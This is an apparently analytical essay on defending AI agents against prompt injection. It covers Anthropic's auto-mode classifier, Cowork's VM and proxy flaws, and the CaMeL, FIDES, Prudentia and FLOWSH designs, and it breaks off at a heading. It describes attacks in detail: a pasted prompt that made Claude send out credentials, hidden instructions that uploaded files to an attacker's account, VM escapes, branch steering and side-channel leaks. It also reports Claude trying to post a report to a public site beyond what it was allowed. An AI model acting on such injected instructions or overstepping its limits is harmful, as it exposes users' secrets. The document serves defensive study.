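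The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and blocks when in doubt. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. The second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first has flagged. Adding it reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised misses to 17% of overeager ones, which gives the figure of 83% caught. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in return for fewer wrongful blocks.

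The 83% figure comes from only 52 overeager actions, all from real sessions. With about nine misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't clearly agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. A fixed rule could require approval for every overwrite, but it couldn't distinguish the overwrites the user had meant to allow from the rest.

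Auto mode did far better than the testers in the experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so having them review everything it let through would have added almost no protection, and 110 dangerous commands would still have passed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

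Newer models resist prompt injection better than Opus 4.7, against which attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% after 100. The Decoder reports that on another Gray Swan test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test three newer models in auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded.

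That last result is weaker than it looks because the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials, which can't rule out a success rate of about 4%. The attacks were also tuned against Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better.

### An attack through the user

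Those tests hid the attacker's instructions in material that the agent read while working. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested an attack through the user instead, by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt was presented as an ordinary request for help, but its routine setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of those runs.

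Defences in the model and its classifiers are meant to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. The attack succeeded 96% of the time, although Anthropic's models resist hidden instructions more than 99% of the time on a first attempt, so a measured miss rate depends heavily on the kind of attack tested.

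Anthropic concludes that only fixed limits on files and network traffic still work in this situation. These limits protect against the attack only if the user can't lift them. Claude Code's sandbox asks the user whether to allow each new domain, and an employee who believes the request is routine may well approve it. A company that wants protection against this attack has to set the limits centrally.

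Anthropic has since changed auto mode so that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even when the user asks. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule no longer depends on what the user intended, but it still relies on detection, because a model has to recognise that an action would send code or secrets out.

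After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. They then added a distinctive marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Settings read too early

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that had a common cause. When someone opens a project folder for the first time, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. A project can contain settings that tell Claude Code to run commands automatically, and Claude Code read these settings at startup, before asking. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could therefore run the stranger's commands without agreeing to trust the project.

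The security catalogue requires that a reference monitor always be invoked, which means it must check every action before it happens, whichever tool is used. Here, the product could read or run a project's settings before the user answered the trust question, so the question couldn't prevent the failure. The model wasn't involved, so neither better training nor a classifier watching its actions would have helped. Anthropic's product now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

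### What an approved domain allows

Cowork's network limit failed even though the proxy applied its rule correctly. The proxy allowed traffic to api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's services, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on its list of approved domains.

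The proxy allowed connections only to approved domains, but Anthropic wanted to keep the user's files from reaching strangers. Restricting domains doesn't ensure that when a domain serves more than one customer. Anthropic's service has many customers at a single address, and the proxy didn't check the key in the request, which determines whose account receives an upload.

Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as granting a capability, in the security sense, for every function the agent can reach at that domain. Approving Anthropic's own domain had let the agent upload to any Anthropic account whose key it could get.

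Similarly, a company might approve a code-sharing site so that its agents can download libraries, which would also let them publish there. Inside Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude once tried to post the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a list that approved the site's domain would have allowed it. Whoever writes such a list therefore needs to know what each service can do, including for people with other accounts, and to check again later, because a service can add an upload function without changing its address.

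Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy, inside the VM, that checks requests to Anthropic's own service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that VM's session, so it blocks any request that uses an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The rule now takes into account whose authority a request uses, which the operating system did not do when Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. Anthropic had to put the check inside the VM because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Unlike labels such as FLOWSH's, the rule still cannot take into account what the agent has read.

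Anthropic also drew a lesson from the part that failed, a proxy it had written itself. gVisor, the hypervisors and the operating systems' filters, which had already faced years of attacks, held up.

### Changes to Cowork's boundary

At first, Cowork's whole agent loop ran inside the VM. If the VM failed to start, Claude couldn't respond, even to help the user find the problem. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host, so only shell commands and code run in the VM. Anthropic says this had minimal security impact, because the VM still limits which files and network addresses those commands and code can reach.

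That argument is fair for code, but the loop also handles files and web pages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, it reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages, and a permission system in the application limits those actions. In the original design, the agent would have stayed inside the VM even if the software mishandled a file request. Now a similar mistake could expose other files on the user's computer. The change improved reliability, but it made part of the guarantee depend on software Anthropic wrote itself, which Anthropic describes as the weakest kind.

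Anthropic moved local tool servers, the programs that give Claude extra tools on the user's machine, out of the VM too. Some had to run on the host anyway to work with other programs there, such as databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs and leaves companies to decide which to allow.

The VM had a more serious weakness. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Accomplish AI showed that Claude could escape it on a Mac and read and write files far outside the connected folder, including stored credentials. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM*, the VM had access to the host's whole file system, and only restrictions inside the VM kept Claude to the connected folder. A flaw in the VM's Linux kernel let the researchers get past those restrictions. Accomplish AI estimated that the weakness exposed about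 500,000 users.

This required no failure of the hypervisor, because Anthropic had set it up to share far more than the user had chosen. According to Anthropic's May account, two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the VM's kernel and would survive an attacker taking full control of the VM. The other four depend on that kernel. The limit to one folder, the guarantee users cared about most, turned out to depend on it too. The finding also qualifies the advice to rely on mature components, since the Linux kernel is about as mature as software gets. A kernel flaw would have mattered much less if the host had shared only the connected folder.

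Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix. It had also rejected a report from another security company, Armadin, about an escape in the Windows version. As SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains, Anthropic objected that the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. That objection is reasonable if the VM's purpose is to keep Claude in, but it doesn't apply to the Mac escape, which started inside the VM.

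### What isolation hides

Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch running programs for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could detect that a VM was running but not what Claude was doing inside it. The isolation that kept Claude away from the rest of the computer also blocked the company's own monitoring.

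Anthropic offered event logs that administrators could collect afterwards, but acknowledged that these did not replace live monitoring. The logs also come from Anthropic's own product, whereas endpoint software gives a company an independent check. In June 2026, the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of how their staff use Claude, still did not include Cowork activity. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* now lists that activity as included.

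Cowork has since moved largely to Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on individual plans have run only there since 6 October 2026, but companies with existing desktop installations can still run Cowork locally. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic attributed the change to complaints that the VM used too much disk space and battery and that work stopped when people closed their laptops (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*).

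The move also means that Claude's code no longer runs on the user's computer, so the escape that Accomplish AI found has no local VM to start from. All traffic leaving the cloud sandbox goes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and the tokens for connected services stay outside the sandbox. Claude can still reach connected folders through a desktop application that checks each request against the user's permissions, so the boundary also depends on that application working correctly.

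Users give up some privacy in return. The language model always ran on Anthropic's servers, so any text Claude read already went there. But in the local version, a script could process a file in the VM without the file leaving the computer. Now the file has to go to Anthropic first. Companies' endpoint software still can't observe the work, because it no longer takes place on their machines.

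## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text out of the agent's plan

Anthropic's sandboxes and proxies limit what an agent can reach, but within those limits Claude still chooses its next step with strangers' text in its prompt. That is how a malicious file caused Cowork to upload a user's other files through an approved domain. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that sets the steps before it opens any outside data. One model turns the user's request into a short program, and ordinary software then runs the program and checks its tool calls against policies.

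### The dual-LLM pattern and its gap

The idea of separating planning from reading predates CaMeL. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant made of two models and an ordinary software controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model has no tools and reads emails, web pages and anything else an outsider might have written.

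If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, store it as VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, and the privileged model tells it to display VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can mislead the quarantined model, but the privileged model, which has the tools, handles only the variable names and never reads the email or the summary.

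Willison allowed one exception, for answers that the controller can verify belong to a fixed set of categories. A choice among eight categories carries at most three bits, which is too little to hold an instruction. He still called his own solution "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and one mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste the whole effort.

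Debenedetti and colleagues found a different weakness in Willison's pattern. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him. The pattern protects the agent's control flow (which tools it calls and in what order) but not its data flow (the values that pass from one step to the next). If the quarantined model extracts an email address from a poisoned document, the attacker can choose the address, and the privileged model will use it without having seen it.

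### One request, step by step

In the example that Debenedetti and colleagues use, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program along these lines:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("latest")
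address  = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title    = ask_quarantined("document Bob asked for", notes, Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, which Debenedetti and colleagues chose because language models already write Python well. An interpreter runs the program and gives every value two tags. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, one tag records the value's sources and the other its permitted readers. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but they work like the labels of information-flow control, not like capabilities in the usual security sense. In simplified form, the tags here are:

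| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | the notes file | people with access to the notes |
| `address`, `title` | the notes file, through the quarantined model | people with access to the notes |
| `document` | the user's drive, selected by a title from the notes | people with access to the document |

Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs the policy for that tool. A policy is a short function that receives the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Suppose this one allows an email if the user supplied the recipient's address, or if the recipient already has permission to read everything in the message.

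Now suppose an outsider who can edit the notes has added two sentences, an instruction to forward the user's inbox to an outside address and a false claim that this address is Bob's. The instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The quarantined model does return the false address, and the interpreter accepts it because it is a well-formed email address. But the policy denies the call, because the address came from the notes rather than the user and its owner isn't a permitted reader of the document. The system can then ask the user whether to go ahead.

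Bob's real address also came from the notes. The policy allows the email if Bob already has access to the document. Otherwise it blocks the email, as it blocked the one to the attacker, because the tags don't distinguish the two addresses. Schneider's theorem gives reason to expect this over-blocking. An attacker can also change the title rather than the address. If the new title belongs to another document that Bob is allowed to read, the agent sends him the wrong document without breaking any rule.

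CaMeL therefore gives two guarantees. The first is that the agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can select among branches already in the plan but can't add new ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which one of CaMeL's creators co-wrote, calls this control-flow integrity. The second guarantee is that CaMeL blocks any tool call that violates its policy. Both are safety properties that a monitor can enforce. To rely on them, people have to trust the interpreter, the tags, the policies and the tool descriptions.

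They also have to trust the request itself. In the Anthropic exercise where an employee pasted in a stranger's prompt, CaMeL's planner would have made stealing the credentials an ordinary step of the program, and only a policy on who may read those credentials could have stopped it. CaMeL also doesn't protect the content of text, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary for the user to act on. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's creators explicitly excluded this problem from their goals.

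### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that two of them, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, had helped build. According to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), AgentDojo has 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. In the security cases, the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction.

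The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that the system solved 67% of the tasks. The June 2025 revision reported 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints later CaMeL results for comparison with its own system. In those results, none of 963 attacks succeeded with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of 963 succeeded with OpenAI's o4-mini.

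CaMeL also requires more computation, because it has to write a program, often rewrite it after an error, and make separate calls to the quarantined model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task as with no defence, the largest increase of any defence it compared.

CaMeL solved far fewer tasks when other researchers ran it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and that none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it completed 49. The choice of model explains some of the difference, and the policies probably explain some too. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it solved. A count of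 solved tasks therefore means little unless the report also gives the model, the policies, and what happened when a policy refused a call.

The evidence on security is more consistent. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each injected instruction over six rounds, learning only whether its previous attempts had worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard, a classifier, from zero with the benchmark's fixed attacks to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. Rewording doesn't help an attacker get past a check on where a value came from, provided the policy is written correctly.

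AgentDojo's attacks no longer separate good defences from bad ones on the strongest models. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL. They attribute this partly to the benchmark's particular attacks and not to immunity. The scoring also has faults. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a related system called FIDES, notes that AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only called a tool without completing the action, or repeated a sentence praising a hotel. The case for CaMeL's security therefore rests more on its design than on these scores, though the scores are still useful for measuring the design's drawbacks.

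### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Much of that loss comes from having to plan before reading. Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they depend on outside content. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" doesn't depend on any. "Pay the bill in this file" depends on the file for the amount and the payee, and CaMeL can handle both as tagged values. "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" depends on the list for the actions themselves, so a planner that isn't allowed to read the list can't write the program.

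Some requests that seem to require reading untrusted text before planning can still be planned in advance. For "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", the program can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and contain a branch for each answer. The event's details remain untrusted, so a policy may still require the user's approval. For the to-do list, either the user has to approve the steps or the system has to let untrusted text choose them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* says the deepest open problem in the area is the lack of any principled account of which such tasks can be secured.

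Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In several runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data from a nearby period, and the plan continued unchanged, whereas an ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution.

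Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder test, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write responses in advance to everything it expected might appear. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

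All those branches give an attacker more to choose from, and Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering. For example, a plan may include a legitimate step that dismisses cookie notices, and an advertisement drawn to look like one can get the agent to click on it without leaving its plan. Policies help little here, because a policy can check the recipient of an email but a click at some point on the screen has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model, but they accept that such defences can only be probabilistic.

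A follow-up, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), adds a restriction on which web hosts the agent may contact, so the guarantee again depends on something software can read exactly. It also merges planning attempts into one plan. Of 55 tasks that a single plan had solved only on a later try, the merged plan solved 27 on the first try.

CaMeL is one of several designs that give up generality for protection. The paper on design patterns that Willison discussed describes six:

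- An action selector can trigger tools but never receives their output.
- Plan-then-execute fixes the tool calls first, as in the example of emailing today's schedule to John Doe.
- Map-reduce gives each untrusted file to a separate model, which may return only something like "yes, this is an invoice".
- Context minimisation removes text once it has served its purpose. A car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database query and then drop the message, so that the customer can't talk it into a discount.
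- The dual-LLM pattern is Willison's.
- Code-then-execute is CaMeL's.

The same paper suggests that a coding agent use a quarantined model to reduce outside documentation to a formal list of functions with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether even this was safe, since a function's name could read as an instruction.

### Writing the policies and answering the prompts

One limitation CaMeL's creators list is that users must write and update the policies that determine which calls are acceptable. For AgentDojo, Nikolaou and colleagues counted 28 policies for tools that change something, plus rules for tagging the output of 46 functions that only return data. One of the simpler policies requires that a new password come from the user. Developers also have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it never receives.

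Willison hopes experts can write sensible defaults once for a common tool such as email. But a company would still have to write its own rules about who may receive what, and Willison admits he has trouble with such policies himself, even after two decades of work on application security.

CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time, so they have no natural way to express a rule such as "if you open an incident ticket, resolve or escalate it before you finish". Because the plan is a program, Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT can convert it into a finite-state model. A model checker, which is software that examines every possible path through the model, then tests it against such rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again.

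In a test based on a security team's work, CaMeLoT caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that they expected single-call policies to miss, which makes the result less impressive. Some of these rules, such as "get approval before disconnecting a machine", are safety properties that a monitor with a little memory could enforce during the run. Checking the plan beforehand adds more for the rule about resolving tickets, because that is a liveness property. But the check shows only that the plan calls the tool for resolving a ticket, not that the call will succeed.

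When a policy refuses a call, the user can approve it anyway, so CaMeL then depends on people reading what they approve. In Nikolaou and colleagues' rerun, which included no attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 of the 97 tasks. If each block became a question, the user would have to answer one on roughly every sixth task. Since none of these questions would involve an attack, the user could get used to saying yes, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done. A question such as "send this document to this address, which came from the meeting notes?" is easier to judge than a shell command, but these studies did not measure whether people judge it better.

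### Leaks that the tags miss

The tags track values, but information can also leak in other ways. CaMeL's creators demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a simple example. If a program repeats a harmless web request as many times as a secret number, anyone who can read the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests, even though none of them contains it.

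Garby and colleagues describe a subtler gap. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is above some threshold. When the balance is lower, the program skips the change, and the variable's old value reveals something about the balance. But the interpreter raises a variable's tag only when it carries out an assignment, so the tag stays the same. Researchers have known of this problem since the 1970s. It is an instance of the limit Schneider identified for monitors that observe a single run.

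They found a second leak outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so the outcome of each run can reveal at most one bit. But CaMeL's surrounding software retries failed runs and doesn't track what each failure reveals, so the bits can add up.

CaMeL has a strict mode intended for such cases. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends switching it on automatically whenever a loop's length depends on a secret, then either blocking any call that changes something or asking the user to approve it. These responses bring back the problems of over-blocking and approval fatigue.

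Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent solved about as many as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and its creators named one as an important next step.

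### When a value becomes text again

Odersky and colleagues, whose system TACIT checks an agent's code before running it, also object that a value loses its tags once it enters a model's conversation as ordinary language. This shouldn't happen within a single CaMeL request, because the planner never receives the values. But it can happen whenever the output of one request becomes part of the next, and Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that it does happen when agents delegate work to each other.

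Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications over Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent's planner read the injected instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. The researchers ran the agents without policies, so this was a failure of control-flow integrity alone.

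They also proved that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted data source, if agents can freely pass tool results in their messages. Some user request will then let untrusted data shape an agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The receiving planner reads the instruction, which the interpreter doesn't allow to depend on any tool's output. Everything else is sent as tagged values that the planner can refer to but not read. On their version of AgentDojo, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the change lowered the average task success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL still relies on the interpreter's tracking, which misses skipped assignments, so its ban on mixing data into instructions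 can fail in those cases.

So far, mostly other researchers have adopted CaMeL's approach. CaMeLoT and multi-CaMeL extend CaMeL's published code, and FIDES keeps the separation but plans one action at a time, hiding tool outputs from the planner. The AI Sequrity Company, where CaMeL's co-author Ilia Shumailov now works, helped develop the screen-based version and multi-CaMeL. Mainstream coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex still choose their steps as they read, which lets them respond to an unexpected error message but leaves them open to injected instructions.

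## FLOWSH: tracking what a shell command has read

Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex do much of their work by running shell commands, which fit poorly into a plan like CaMeL's. An email tool has one effect and its call includes the recipient, so the system can check the call against a policy before running it. A command that runs a script may read any file, contact any server and start other programs, and the command's text often doesn't show which files, servers or programs are involved. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs the command in isolation, records what it reads, and uses that record to decide which of the command's effects may reach the user's files or the internet.

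FLOWSH grew out of two earlier systems from Microsoft and its collaborators, FIDES (2025) and Prudentia (2026). All three use information-flow control. Kim and colleagues also measured how much useful work the checks prevent.

### Combining labels

Each item of data gets an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is the set of people or services allowed to read it. Public data has everyone in its reader set. When an agent derives something from several inputs, the result is trusted only if every input is trusted, and its readers are those who may read every input. In symbols, the join of two labels is

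(*I*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*I*₂, *R*₂) = (*I*₁ ⊔ *I*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

where *I* is the integrity label, *R* is the reader set, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to learn the figures yet. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply without approval.

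The label doesn't depend on what the reply contains, so a reply that only thanks Marco for his patience gets the same label as one that quotes the figures. Because a join can add restrictions but never remove them, the agent's label becomes more restrictive as the agent reads. Researchers call this problem label creep.

### When the agent may act

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which introduced FIDES, sets out two policies. The integrity policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to act and the action's relevant arguments depend solely on trusted data. The confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only to recipients in the data's reader set.

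For an action that sends data, a designer can require both policies or accept either one. Accepting either one gives what security researchers call robust declassification. Declassifying data means releasing it to someone outside its reader set, and it is robust if an attacker can't cause the release. Here, the agent can release secrets only when no untrusted data has influenced it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to a new supplier, and the agent has read only the user's own trusted files. The supplier isn't in the contract's reader set, but no outsider could have caused the request, so the system assumes the user meant it and allows it.

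| What the agent has read | May it send data to a stranger? |
|---|---|
| trusted and public | yes, under either policy |
| trusted and secret | yes, under the integrity policy |
| untrusted and public | yes, under the confidentiality policy |
| untrusted and secret | only with approval |

The exception for trusted, secret data is large. If the model misunderstands the request, or acts on an aim of its own, it can send a medical letter labelled trusted to anyone and still pass the check. The exception also covers a stranger's prompt that the user pastes in, since these systems, like CaMeL, trust the user's messages. Kim and colleagues note that removing the exception would catch such releases but require more approvals. They kept it in all their tests of FLOWSH, so their results cover attacks from outside, not a model that misbehaves unprompted.

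### Planning around the labels

The simplest way to use labels is to keep one for the whole conversation, but then a single untrusted email blocks every later consequential action. In the FIDES tests, which used the now outdated GPT-4o, adding the policies to an ordinary agent this way cut its completion rate on banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%.

Like CaMeL, FIDES reduces the damage by hiding tool outputs in variables and having a quarantined model process them, but it hides only outputs that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. Its planner, unlike CaMeL's, can also open a variable partway through a task, and the conversation then takes on the variable's label. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and record this limit in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse an untrusted paragraph. With its policies on, FIDES completed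 52.5% of the banking tasks.

Its secrecy guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. It requires only that, for any fixed sequence of steps, changing the secret data doesn't change what those steps write to public places. A secret may still influence which steps the agent takes, so anyone who can observe its tool calls might learn something about the secret from their order. FIDES allows this because full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in an agent's prompt.

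*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, which is built on top of FIDES. Prudentia's planner receives the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them, and it has to justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do them all, when the user might otherwise have to approve ten separate actions.

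Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare a protected agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that a careful company would supervise closely. With OpenAI's o3-mini, when they required the ordinary agent to ask before every consequential action, it completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without an approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 in total against 36.8).

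These counts give endorsements and approvals equal weight, although a mistaken endorsement can do more harm. Once a user endorses an email, the agent can act on every line of it without asking again, so the user has to notice any injected line beforehand. A user who approves actions one at a time can still refuse one that looks odd. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would always decide correctly.

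### How FLOWSH runs a command

FLOWSH starts each command in a new sandbox, where it can exchange data with the rest of the computer and the internet only through files and a network proxy. The command begins with the label of the agent's conversation, since anything the agent has read may have shaped the command. FLOWSH then updates the label as the command runs:

label of command = conversation ⊔ hidden variables used ⊔ files read ⊔ servers contacted

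FLOWSH uses a monitor in the operating system's kernel to record every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. The monitor identifies files by an internal number rather than by name, so reaching a file through a link doesn't hide it. FLOWSH treats opening a file as reading all of it. If records arrive too quickly, FLOWSH pauses the command to catch up, and if it still loses a record, it assumes that the command may have read anything.

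The proxy checks each network request against the label before forwarding it. Even a request to fetch a web page counts as sending data. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy blocks it and the command continues without it. The agent can then ask for approval and try again.

File changes go into a temporary layer that the command can use but other programs can't. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks which files the command changed and either applies all the changes or asks the user to approve or reject them together. FLOWSH can therefore hold back file changes like an edit automaton, but it has to decide about network requests immediately.

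FLOWSH saves each label in the file's metadata, which commands in the sandbox can't alter. If the agent summarises a secret document in a file today, the summary is still labelled secret when a new conversation opens it next week. *Tether*, which describes a similar system built in parallel, gives an example of why file labels matter. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, then copies a secret inventory into the report and repeats the same upload command. A fixed list of approved commands and sites would treat both uploads alike. Tether allows the first and blocks the second, because the report's label has changed.

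### A research task with a poisoned PDF

Kim and colleagues illustrate FLOWSH with a user who wants to compare published research with their own project, whose design document is confidential. One paper the agent downloads, acme.pdf, contains an instruction to install a package called acme-compare and run it on the design document. An attacker wrote the package, which sends the document to the attacker's server.

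| Step | Label afterwards | What FLOWSH does |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web and download papers | untrusted, public | allows it, since the agent has read nothing secret |
| Read the design document | untrusted, secret | allows it, since nothing leaves the computer |
| Extract text from the papers into the project folder | untrusted, secret | allows it and labels the new files |
| Install the attacker's package | untrusted, secret | asks the user, because this would change protected files |
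| Run the package on the design document | untrusted, secret | asks the user, because the document would go to a stranger |

Asking before every command would interrupt the user at harmless steps too, and in the paper's example the user keeps answering yes. A sandbox permissive enough for the whole task also allows the attack, and one that blocks all untrusted sites and confidential files prevents the agent from making the comparison.

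But FLOWSH would also have stopped some harmless steps. If the agent had needed one more paper after reading the others and the design document, its label would already have been untrusted and secret, so FLOWSH would have held up the download. The two-state monitor similarly stopped an agent from fetching a blank insurance form after it had read the medical letter.

### Five defences compared

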